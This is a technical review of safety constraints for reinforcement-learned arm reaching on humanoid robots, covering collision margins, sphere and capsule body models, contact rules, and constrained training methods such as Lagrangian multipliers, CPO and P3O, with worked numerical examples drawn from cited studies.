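# Safety constraints for reinforcement-learned reaching on humanoid robots: avoiding obstacles in training, in verification and on the physical robot

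## The reaching task and where it can go wrong

A humanoid robot has roughly the body plan of a person, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Reaching is the movement that brings a hand to an object, and it comes before almost everything the robot does with its hands. Engineers can compute each reach with a motion planner, or they can train the robot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The score includes only what its designers put into it, so a trained robot may reach the object reliably and still knock over whatever is in the way, strike a bystander or drive a forearm into its own chest. Safety constraints are the conditions engineers add to prevent this, such as a minimum gap between forearm and obstacle. Research on humanoid robot safety is still young. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed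 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concern physical safety, including collisions and falls, and that the key safety standards lag behind the technology.

### One reach, command by command

Suppose the robot has to pick up a cup that stands behind a bottle on a table. Its arm has seven joints: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. Six would be enough to put the hand at a chosen position and angle. The seventh lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still, which helps the arm get around the bottle, but it also means that the position of the hand does not determine where the elbow is.

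*Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein, 2026) describes a policy trained for an arm of this kind, the left arm of the 35-kilogram Unitree G1. A policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next motion command. Every hundredth of a second, this policy takes in 21 numbers: the angles and speeds of the seven joints, three for the distance between hand and target, three for the difference in orientation, and the fraction left of a three-second time limit. It puts out seven numbers between −1 and 1, one per joint. Software scales each to a shift of at most 0.167 radians, just under 10 degrees, in that joint's target angle, and a low-level controller drives the motors towards the new targets. At the training speed limit of 2.5 radians per second, a straight arm half a metre long carries the hand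 about 1.25 cm between commands.

None of those 21 numbers describes the bottle, and a policy with only these inputs cannot steer around an obstacle. Deniz and colleagues studied reaching in free space, with apple picking and battery life in mind. In *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets*, Gadde, Mailk and colleagues (2026) add information about obstacles on another humanoid, the Digit V3. Two depth cameras, at chest and pelvis height, produce a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces in view. A learned layer relates these points to 37 points on the robot's body and on whatever it is holding, and alters the commands before they reach an existing controller that keeps the robot upright. For reaching, the team used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" with access to the exact shelf geometry in simulation, then trained the deployed version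 to imitate that teacher from camera data.

In simulated reaches into shelves and cabinets, the existing controller alone finished without contact in 41 to 45% of attempts. The added layer raised this to 95% in the easiest setting and 81% in the tightest. In the tightest setting with an object in the hand, it was 72%. The physical robot made light contact with its surroundings in a few scenarios, and its cameras miss some obstacles above and behind it.

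Policies differ in what they command. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 benchmark, compares policies that output target joint angles with policies that output changes to add to the current angles. In *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026), the policy sends joint velocities to a two-armed mobile robot 40 times a second. Other policies set motor torques directly.

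The choice of command matters for safety because a position command describes a configuration of the arm, which software can check against the scene before anything moves. A torque command can be checked this way only after predicting how the arm will respond. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) checks position commands while training a four-joint arm mounted on a vehicle. The policy proposes a change in joint angles fifty times a second, and the software examines five configurations along the way. It discards the command if, in any of them, the arm touches the ground, the vehicle or another part of itself. Limiting a position command does not by itself limit the arm's motion, however. In the hardware trials of Deniz and colleagues, joint speeds peaked at 8.79 radians per second, more than three times the limit that applied in training.

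### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning describes the task as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, this consists of a set of states (for instance the joint angles), a set of actions (the motor commands), the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each such step, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward:

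η(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Deniz and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At 100 steps a second, a reward one second away therefore counts about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately.

"Markov" means assuming that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption is harder to satisfy with cameras, because an image can miss part of the present state. If the forearm hides a bottle from view, the bottle is still on the table but doesn't appear in the latest image. Gadde and colleagues give their network a memory partly for this reason.

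In the G1 experiment, the policy receives rewards for progress towards the target and closeness to it, with a bonus of 700 for arriving within 4 cm and 8.6 degrees. It receives small penalties for elapsed time, abrupt changes of speed and high torque. After five million steps of simulated practice, nearly 14 hours of arm movement, the policy reached 69.9% of 1,000 random targets. On the physical robot, all 30 trials ended within tolerance, though the researchers had first screened out targets that the arm could not reach or that were too close to the torso.

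This reward has no term for collisions. The obvious remedy is to add a penalty for them, but its size is hard to choose. In simulations of a two-link arm, Pham and colleagues found that the arm never learned to avoid collisions with a small penalty and stayed near its starting pose with a very large one.

Most such policies are also stochastic, meaning they assign a probability to each possible action and then draw one. Training needs this variation because repeating the current best guess every time would never reveal a better movement. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Deniz and colleagues used, even rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. As a result, the command that sends the elbow into the bottle also keeps some probability. Suppose that probability is one in 10,000 at each draw. A three-second reach takes 300 draws, and if they are independent, the chance of at least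 one bad command is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%.

Engineers can switch off the random sampling of actions once training ends, as Deniz and colleagues did for their evaluation. This prevents errors caused by an unlucky sample, but sensor noise remains, and in some states the network's most probable action is still wrong.

### The case for a motion planner

A motion planner uses a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings to search for a path along which the robot touches nothing. If the model is right and the arm follows the path, the arm will not collide with anything. This is a strong argument for using a planner to reach a cup behind a stationary bottle, and the planner is probably a better choice than a learned policy when a good model of the table is available.

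Planned movements can also use much less energy. Deniz and colleagues compared their policy with a minimum-jerk trajectory, a smooth curve between two arm configurations. The arm reached every target when it followed the trajectory, using an average of 22 joules, compared with 98 joules for the policy's successful attempts. The comparison favors the trajectory because the researchers supplied its final joint angles but gave the policy only the desired hand pose. However, calculating joint angles from a hand pose is standard in robotics.

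Planners can also be fast and plan for more than one arm. *cuRoboV2* (2026) presents collision-aware planning for the whole body of robots with many joints. It argues that competing reactive methods need retraining for each robot, generalise poorly beyond their training conditions and cannot guarantee that they will avoid collisions. *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes a planner that keeps replanning as obstacles move and that succeeded more often in simulation than two rival methods.

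The main reason to use learning is to handle scenes that change unpredictably, such as when a second person reaches for the same cup. In a controlled comparison reported in *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026), classical planners succeeded almost every time when hazards moved predictably, and reinforcement learning did worse. When hazards moved at random, the planners needed much more computing time to maintain their success rate and their paths grew longer, while the learned policy stayed steady and fast.

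Learned arm controllers show a similar advantage. *Deep Reactive Policy* (2025) reports better results than classical planners in simulation and on real arms, especially when the arm had to react, provided the point clouds were reasonably accurate. *Flow Motion Policy* (2026) matches the success rates of sampling-based planners with much less planning time. Both systems learned from examples of motion, so their results are stronger evidence for learned control in general than for reinforcement learning, and neither result comes from a humanoid.

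Engineers can combine a planner with local correction. The layer that Gadde and colleagues built accepts hand targets from a planner and corrects them locally when the planned motion would touch something.

### What a humanoid adds

A humanoid has more parts of its own body to hit than an arm bolted to a bench. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) lists 29 pairs of body parts to check for self-collision on a humanoid, including the two elbows with each other and the left elbow with three sections of the torso. When both arms work at once, each is a moving obstacle for the other. In a more detailed simulation of the G1, the arm could also get stuck when reaching for targets less than 10 cm in front of the torso, with the hand up to 54 degrees from its intended orientation. This failure did not occur in the simpler training simulator.

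The robot must also stay upright while the arm moves. Accelerating an arm pushes back on the torso, and *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports signs that uncontrolled arm motion can make walking less stable, so a sudden swerve to avoid the bottle might make the robot fall. Deniz and colleagues held the legs and torso fixed in simulation, so their simulated success rates don't account for this risk.

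An emergency stop that cuts the power brings an ordinary industrial arm to a harmless standstill, but it makes a humanoid fall over. A balancing robot's controller must actively maintain its safe state, a problem that Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, point out that a controlled stop can itself fail, depending on the robot's posture and motion when the stop begins. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), a stopping policy for the G1 succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starts, which leaves roughly 6,500 failures. Designers who rely on stopping the robot when in doubt have to allow for such failures.

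### Three strengths of safety claim

The claim that the robot reaches the cup "safely" can mean very different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts such claims by strength.

The weakest safety claim is that the average cost is low. Suppose each hundredth of a second in contact adds 1 to the cost, and the expected total must stay below 0.1 per reach. Over 1,000 reaches, the expected total must then stay below 100. A policy that brushes the bottle for a hundredth of a second in 99 separate reaches would satisfy this limit, but so would one that presses against someone's hand for 0.99 seconds in a single reach.

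The first of these two policies collides in about 10% of reaches and the second in 0.1%, so the second is safer if judged by collision probability. But the second policy's one collision may be the only one that hurts anybody, so the definition of a collision needs as much care as the number. The period also matters, because a bound of one in 10,000 on each command still permits collisions in up to 3% of reaches of 300 commands.

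The strongest claim is that no collision occurs under stated assumptions. For the cup and bottle, the assumptions might be that the bottle stands within 1 cm of its measured position, the arm follows its commands within a known error, and nothing else enters the space. Brunke and colleagues stress that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formal description, so this one no longer applies if someone slides the bottle 5 cm to the left.

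### Where engineers can impose safety

During training, engineers can penalise contact, limit its expected cost or prevent the robot from trying dangerous actions. At run time, a safety filter can check each of the policy's commands and change any that would be unsafe. Verification examines the finished policy, by proof or by a systematic search for failures. Researchers did this in 2013 for a reaching policy on the iCub humanoid, but Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that neural networks make such analysis hard. Testing runs the policy on the physical robot among real obstacles and measures how often and how hard the robot hits them.

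## Writing down what counts as unsafe

Engineers need a test that software can apply to any pose of the robot before they can penalise collisions, block them or estimate how likely they are. The test requires the distance between every part of the robot and every obstacle to stay above a minimum. The shapes used to model the robot and the size of that minimum determine which collisions the test detects and how much of the workspace the robot can still reach.

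### Measuring the gap

The signed distance between two bodies is the width of the gap between them, and it is negative when they overlap. For two spheres it is

d = ‖p − c‖ − r₁ − r₂

where p and c are the centres and r₁ and r₂ the radii. Software computes the positions of the robot's spheres from its joint angles. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* applies this formula to the G1 and requires at least 5 cm between the robot and any obstacle, and 1 cm between one part of the robot and another.

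For a two-link arm moving in a plane, the signed distance between the hand and an obstacle can be calculated by hand. The arm's shoulder is at the origin and each link is 0.30 m long. The hand, a disc of radius 0.05 m, starts at (0.15, 0.35) and has to reach a target at (0.45, 0.10). An obstacle of radius 0.08 m has its centre at (0.45, 0.35). At the start, the centres of the hand and obstacle are 0.30 m apart, so the signed distance is 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.17 m. At the target it is 0.12 m. A straight line from start to target passes 0.192 m from the obstacle's centre, which leaves a gap of 0.062 m at the narrowest point.

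### Choosing the margin

A robot needs some of that gap because it can't react or stop instantly, or know exactly where the obstacle is. Suppose the hand moves at 0.5 m/s. It travels 2.5 cm during the 0.05 s the control system takes to react, then another 2.5 cm as the arm brakes at 5 m/s². The cameras may also misplace the obstacle by 2 cm, which brings the total allowance to 7 cm. Adding this to the two radii gives a padded radius, the smallest acceptable distance between the centre of the hand and the centre of the obstacle.

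| Allowance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | radius | 0.080 |
| Hand | radius | 0.050 |
| Delay | 0.05 s × 0.5 m/s | 0.025 |
| Braking | (0.5 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 5 m/s²) | 0.025 |
| Sensing error | assumed bound | 0.020 |
| Padded radius | sum | 0.200 |

The straight line now fails the test by 8 mm, so the hand has to make a small detour or slow down. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that a minimum separation translates into a speed limit. At 0.44 m/s, the hand travels 4.1 cm during the delay and braking instead of 5 cm, and the straight line passes.

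If the hand speeds up to 1 m/s, the padded radius grows to 0.30 m, so the hand would start on the edge of the forbidden disc and the target would lie 5 cm inside it. A fixed radius is also stricter than necessary when the hand is moving past the obstacle, because the allowances for delay and braking are sized for a hand heading straight for the obstacle.

The robot needs a much larger margin around people than around fixed obstacles because people move. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the separation distance from an industrial specification as a sum like the one above, plus the distance the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. The default walking speed is 1.6 m/s. In the two-link example, the robot takes 0.15 s to react and brake, and a person can walk 0.24 m in that time. This would increase the padded radius to 0.44 m, which is more than the distance from the obstacle to either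 the hand or the target.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which the UR10e, an industrial arm with a reaction time of 4 ms and a stopping time of 100 ms, must stay at least 0.236 m from a person. The person's own movement accounts for 0.166 m of this, the arm's stopping distance for 0.050 m, and the distance the arm covers before it reacts for 0.020 m. The total excludes any error in locating the person, which depends on the sensors.

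Software measures the gap between the arm and an obstacle only at separate moments, so a fast arm could pass through a thin obstacle between two checks. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) deals with this by checking intermediate poses and responding to the first one in which bodies collide. If the obstacle is stationary, a simpler way to prevent this is to keep every part of the arm from traveling farther than the current gap before the next check.

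### Covering the robot with simple shapes

Robot links have irregular surfaces, and measuring distances between detailed models of them is slow. Engineers therefore cover each link with spheres or a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). The signed distance between two capsules is the distance between their centre lines minus both radii. *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2023) also covers a human body with 15 capsules.

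A capsule fits a round forearm closely, but a row of spheres bulges beyond it. To cover a cylinder of length L and radius r with n equal spheres, each sphere needs a radius of √(r² + (L/2n)²). For a link 0.30 m long and 0.05 m in radius, three spheres need a radius of 7.1 cm. This makes the modelled arm about 4 cm wider than the real one, so the test will reject some openings that the arm could pass through. Six spheres cut the extra width to just over 1 cm but double the number of distances to compute. *DawnIK* (2023), a system for controlling several arms at once, uses an average of three spheres per link.

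Nechyporenko, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MorphIt*, measured the effect in simulation on a seven-joint Franka Panda arm. They compared three sphere-placement methods that had missed no collisions in their tests. With six spheres per link, a motion planner solved 79%, 88% or 91% of problems in cluttered scenes, depending on how closely the spheres fitted. The loosest-fitting method needed 16 spheres per link to get the arm through a narrow gap between two cubes, while the tightest needed six.

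Making the cover smaller can also make it unsafe. A quick automatic method in the same comparison left parts of the links uncovered and missed more collisions than any other method. Engineers sometimes go to the opposite extreme and wrap a whole humanoid in one cylinder. This is reasonable for walking across a room but useless for reaching, because any cylinder wide enough to contain the outstretched arm will overlap the table.

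Margins also reduce the space the arm can move through. With the 5 cm margin used on the G1, a forearm 10 cm thick needs an opening at least 20 cm wide. In a narrower one, the arm cannot keep the margin on both sides, because moving away from one side brings it closer to the other.

### The robot's own body and joints

The same distance test prevents self-collision, but it can't include every pair of body parts. The upper arm always touches the shoulder, so a test of that pair would always report a collision. *DawnIK* leaves out adjacent links and links that can never collide. The G1 model's 19 spheres form 171 possible pairs, and the researchers check only the 29 mentioned earlier.

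All 29 pairs include a shoulder, an elbow or a hand, and none includes a knee. This suits a robot that stands at a cabinet, but a robot that crouches to pick something up could hit its own knee without failing the test. *Whole-Body Planning for Humanoids Navigating Confined Spaces via Self-Collision Avoidance References* (2026) models the knees, ankles and palms as spheres and the torso as a capsule.

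Each joint also has limits on its angle q, speed q̇, acceleration q̈ and torque τ:

q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max, |q̇| ≤ q̇_max, |q̈| ≤ q̈_max, |τ| ≤ τ_max

Angle limits shrink the region the hand can reach. If the elbow of the two-link arm can bend by at most 120 degrees, the hand cannot come closer than 0.30 m to the shoulder. If the elbow bends only one way, as a person's does, the arm has one possible pose for each hand position instead of two, and that pose may put the forearm near the obstacle.

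Torque limits affect the margin through the equation of motion, τ = M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q), where M describes the arm's inertia, c the forces that arise from its motion and g the load from gravity. Holding up an outstretched arm uses some of the available torque and can leave less for braking. The arm must therefore be able to brake at the example's 5 m/s² even in its weakest pose. At half that deceleration, the braking distance doubles and the padded radius becomes 0.225 m.

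In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) turned several such limits into training signals for a fixed six-joint arm. They assigned a separate cost of 1 whenever the body of the arm collides, the hand exceeds 0.5 m/s or a joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit, so designers can set a different limit for each cost.

### Setting an acceptable probability

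A margin works for errors with a known maximum size. Other hazards depend on chance, such as whether a second person will reach for the same cup. Suppose the probability of a collision during a reach must not exceed 0.01, and the robot can take either a close path or a wide path past an obstacle. The wide path has a collision probability of 0.005. The close path has a collision probability of 0.1, but it is quicker and earns 0.05 more reward.

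Over 1,000 reaches, the close path would cause about 100 collisions and the wide path about five, while the limit is an average of ten. A robot trained only to maximize reward will take the close path, even though it exceeds the limit. Engineers can write this kind of limit in probabilistic temporal logic, a notation that model-checking software can process.

The requirement also has to define the event it counts. In this example, a collision means the signed distance reaches zero at any moment during the reach. Counting every entry into the padded disc would give a higher number, because the hand can enter the disc without touching anything.

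### Requirements that permit contact

Reaching for a cup ends with touching it, so a ban on all contact would rule out the task. Lee and colleagues change the rule during the task. In "Protective" mode, no part of the arm, including the gripper, may touch its surroundings. Their pick-and-place software switches to "Engage" mode, which allows only the gripper to make contact, when it has found a way to grasp the object.

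In a crowded cupboard, the robot may also have to push past objects other than its target. *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) allows this as long as no bottle tips more than 15 degrees. The simulated Franka arm moves its hand in a horizontal plane among bottles 20 cm tall and 10 cm wide. The bottles' weight and friction vary from trial to trial, and the robot is not given either value.

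Predicting how dozens of bottles will push each other is too slow to do while the arm is moving, so Jin and colleagues trained a neural network as a barrier function, a function whose value should be non-negative when a situation is safe. The network takes in the robot's proposed next position and the recent movement of one bottle, both measured relative to that bottle. Recent movement is indirect evidence of hidden causes. For example, a bottle that slides left when pushed forward is probably pressing against another.

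The training data came from 1,200 simulated runs with only four bottles, in which a simple controller backed away whenever a bottle neared the limit. Training pushes the network's output above zero for safe examples and below zero for unsafe ones. It also penalises any output that falls too quickly from one step to the next, with a small allowance for errors in what the network has learned about contact.

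The first version was too cautious and left the robot stuck. The team therefore restarted the simulator from situations near the boundary between safe and unsafe, applied the action that the network rated safest and recorded what happened. They retrained on the corrected labels and repeated this for 47 batches.

At run time, the software evaluates the network for each bottle and uses the lowest value. If the planned move scores below zero, it samples similar moves and picks the closest one that passes. Computation grows only linearly with the number of bottles.

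The team ran 100 trials with each method among 4, 10, 20 and 40 bottles. The refined network reached the target safely more often than the alternatives, including a classical method that pushes the hand away from obstacles. With the larger of two error allowances, it kept every bottle within the limit in the scenes with 4 and 10 bottles. It sometimes failed with 20 and 40, where the worst tilt in failed trials averaged 17.7 and 18.9 degrees. When the hand moved straight to the target, those averages ranged from 46 to 68 degrees.

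A uniform cylinder of this shape topples at about 27 degrees, so many of the bottles that exceeded the limit by a few degrees may have rocked back upright. Still, the failures show that the trained network does not always keep bottles within the limit. The team has not yet tried it on a physical robot or with the whole arm moving freely. The requirement is also narrow, since a bottle that slides upright to the edge of the table satisfies it.

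A tilt limit can't protect a person, so contact with people calls for limits on force and pressure, which safety standards set. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that the company's humanoids can strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

### Collisions the test can miss

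A test that checks only the hand can miss a forearm that is too close to the obstacle. In the two-link example, when the hand is at the target and the elbow is bent towards the obstacle, the hand is 0.25 m from the obstacle's centre and the nearest point on the forearm is 0.222 m away. If the obstacle were 3 cm closer to the target, the hand would still pass at 0.22 m, but a forearm as thick as the hand would fail at 0.196 m.

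Nechyporenko and colleagues saw this kind of error in a simulated task where an arm had to push a rotating object. When the planner modeled the arm with only three spheres, at the wrist and fingertip, it planned motions that swept the rest of the arm through the object. The arm completed the task in 20 of 50 trials. With 126 spheres covering every link, it succeeded in 44.

Picking something up changes the robot's shape. Lee and colleagues represent the held object with a box, and users can change its size while the robot is working. If the model instead enlarged the hand in every direction, a spoon that extends 15 cm beyond the hand would raise the padded radius to 0.35 m and put the target off limits. Larger boxes made the arm keep out of a larger area around the table and obstacle. During training, though, the software measures distances only from the box's eight corners, so a thin post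 could touch the middle of a long side without triggering the tool cost.

Obstacles that the cameras can't see are harder to allow for, because a sensing margin of 2 cm doesn't help if the obstacle is missing from the model. Partly hidden obstacles also look smaller than they are. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, one classical controller never hit a stationary obstacle when it had the exact shape and position, but it collided in 16% of trials when it estimated the shape from the visible points. Software that removed the robot's own body from the camera data also sometimes deleted parts of obstacles that were very close to the arm.

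A humanoid's arms and hands often block the view from its head. Kim, Srouji and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *ARMOR* by putting 40 small depth sensors on the arms of a GR1 humanoid. In simulation, the same learned policy had 63.7% fewer collisions when it used these sensors instead of four depth cameras, one on the head and three around the robot. The arm sensors update only 15 times a second, so a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 3.3 cm between readings, more than the 2.5 cm the example allows for delay.

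## Penalties and cost limits during training

The simplest way to train a robot to avoid collisions is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it hits something. If the cost c is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the robot trains on the reward

r′ = r − λc

where λ is the size of the penalty. This works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the result depends heavily on λ, as Pham and colleagues found with their two-link arm.

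### Why a tuned penalty jumps

In the earlier choice between two paths, the close path earns 0.05 more reward than the wide one but has a collision probability of 0.1 instead of 0.005. If the wide path's reward counts as zero, the expected rewards after the penalty are

close: 0.05 − 0.1λ
wide: −0.005λ

The two paths are equally good when λ = 0.05/0.095, or about 0.53. The best policy always takes the close path if the penalty is smaller than this, and always takes the wide path if it is larger. Raising λ from 0.52 to 0.53 therefore cuts collisions by a factor of 20. No value of λ makes the robot collide at exactly the limit of ten collisions in 1,000 reaches.

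The best policy within that limit mixes the paths. If it takes the close path with probability p, the limit requires 0.1p + 0.005(1 − p) ≤ 0.01, so p can be at most 0.005/0.095, or about 0.053. In 1,000 reaches, the robot would take the close path about 53 times, and those reaches would cause more than half of the ten expected collisions. The mixture earns only 0.0026 more reward per reach than the wide path alone, so an engineer could sensibly reject it and choose a large penalty.

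However, engineers don't know in advance how large the penalty must be. The threshold depends on the scale of the reward and on collision probabilities that change as the robot learns. Doubling the reward for speed, for example, raises the threshold to 1.05, so with a penalty of 0.6 the robot now takes the close path instead of the wide one.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the desired policy. A real arm can choose among many clearances, so its behaviour may change more gradually than in the two-path case, but large jumps still happen. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot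 accumulated very high safety costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the cost separate. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, J_R(π), among those that satisfy

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Designers choose the limit d instead of the penalty. The limit is easier to justify because it refers to something measurable, such as collisions per reach.

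Discounting complicates that reading. With γ = 0.99 and 100 commands a second, a contact at the end of a three-second reach counts about 5% as much as a contact at the start (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A policy could touch an object for one time step at the end of 20% of its reaches and still meet a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost. Engineers should therefore measure the undiscounted collision rate before comparing a policy with its safety requirement.

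The usual way to handle the limit is to combine both totals in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ, called the multiplier, plays the part of the penalty, but the software adjusts it during training. After each improvement of the policy, it applies

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

where α sets the step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, which rises while the cost is above the limit and can fall once the policy is safe.

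Suppose the multiplier λ in the path example starts at 0, α is 1, and training finds the best policy after every update. The close path exceeds the limit by 0.09, so λ rises by 0.09 per update and passes the threshold of 0.53 after six updates. The policy then switches to the wide path, which is 0.005 under the limit, and λ slowly falls until the policy switches back. After that, one round with the close path alternates with 18 rounds with the wide path. On average, the close path is used in one round in 19, which is the best mixture, but each individual policy always takes the same path. If training stops in a round with the close path, the robot keeps a policy with ten times the permitted collision rate.

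Calvo-Fullana and colleagues fix this by giving the policy the multiplier as an input and continuing to update the multiplier while the robot works. In the example, the robot would then take the close path about once every 19 reaches.

Oscillation is also a practical problem, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as widely recognised even for methods with a single multiplier. Achiam and colleagues saw the cost spike when their four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler simulated agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. Newer update rules react faster, including one in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which has only simulation results so far.

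### From constrained policy optimisation to P3O

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation to keep every intermediate policy close to the cost limit. Their algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost stays under the limit. It recomputes the multiplier at each update, so the multiplier does not lag. If the policy already exceeds the limit by too much, the next update only reduces the cost.

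The guarantee for each new policy is

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γa/(1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted change in the policy and a is the largest extra cost, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action is expected to add. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.1, the second term is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. The case for the method is its performance in experiments, where it usually kept the cost near the limit.

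Five years later, *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simpler algorithm, P3O. It extends proximal policy optimisation, a popular algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. P3O first runs the current policy π_k and records rewards and costs. From these it estimates two "advantages" for each action. A_R is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same measure for cost.

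The algorithm then adjusts the new policy π. Let ρ be the probability of an action under π divided by its probability under π_k. The reward part of the loss is

L_R = E[−min(ρA_R, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A_R)]

Minimising L_R makes rewarding actions more likely. The clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, which removes the incentive to move much further from the old policy. The cost part is

L_C = E[max(ρA_C, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A_C)] + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d)

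Its first term estimates how the update would change the cost, and its second measures how far the old policy is above or below the limit. P3O minimises

L = L_R + κ max(0, L_C)

so the cost affects the update only when the predicted total exceeds the limit. The policy then collects new data and the cycle starts again.

This small change removes the jump in the path example. The quantity to maximise becomes 0.05p − κ max(0, 0.095p − 0.005). With κ = 1, this quantity rises as the robot takes the close path more often, until p reaches 0.053, and then falls. The best p stays at 0.053 for every κ above 0.53, so engineers no longer have to find a precise value of κ. Zhang and colleagues proved the general result, which requires κ to be at least as large as the largest multiplier of the constrained problem. They also showed that a very large κ magnifies the errors that come from using the old policy's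 data to evaluate the new one.

They compared the algorithms on two simulated tasks, running in a circle and gathering objects while avoiding bombs, with five training runs each.

| Algorithm | Circle: reward | Circle: cost (limit 50) | Gather: reward | Gather: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
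| Proximal policy optimisation with a multiplier | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |

On the two tasks, neither of which involves an arm, P3O earned the most reward and stayed near both limits. Of the three methods, only the multiplier method kept its average cost within both limits, which may matter more to someone building a robot that works near people.

The choice of limit can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks*, Khan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Panda arm to grasp objects near an obstacle, with a cost of 1 for each time step in contact with it. Adding a multiplier reduced the average cost from 13.11 to 10.96. But the limit was 25, which the ordinary policy already met, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the constraint works.

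### P3O on an arm

Lee and colleagues' collision-avoidance system for a fixed six-joint arm is the closest test of P3O for reaching. They first trained a network to identify occupied parts of the workspace from depth-camera data, and a "safety critic" to estimate the risk of a future collision on a scale from 0 to 1. They then froze both and used P3O to train the avoidance policy, entirely in simulation.

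At run time, a conventional controller computes the joint angles, using the policy's output as its starting guess. When the critic's estimate rises above 0.8, the policy takes over. This split keeps the arm accurate in open space, where the policy alone had much larger position errors.

The researchers ran 50 simulated trials per condition, with an obstacle that was either stationary or moving towards the hand's path. The arm never hit the stationary obstacle, but it collided in 6% of trials when the obstacle moved at 0.2 m/s and in 36% at 0.4 m/s. A classical method that pushes the arm away from obstacles, using a learned estimate of distance, collided in 4%, 8% and 38% of trials in the same three conditions. With a moving obstacle, the two methods differed by one trial at each speed. When the classical method had the obstacle's exact position and shape, its collision rate at 0.4 m/s fell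 to 18%, so better perception would probably help more than a different way of training the policy.

A larger test used 20,000 simulated episodes of ten seconds each. With all contact forbidden, the arm's body collided in 0.42% of episodes and the arm completed the task in 67.3%. When the team trained perception and control together from scratch with the same algorithm, collisions rose to 2.51% and success fell to 10%. The low average in this test is compatible with the 36% rate in the harder one, so an engineer who checks only the average over varied scenes could miss a situation in which the robot collides about a third of the time.

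### Barrier conditions as costs on a walking humanoid

A collision cost arrives only when it is too late to avoid the collision. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, derive an earlier warning from control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a robot may use up its safety margin. Let h be the distance to an obstacle minus the required margin. The condition for each step is

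h_next ≥ (1 − β)h_now

where β is a fraction between 0 and 1. Any shortfall becomes a cost, which P3O then tries to keep within its limit.

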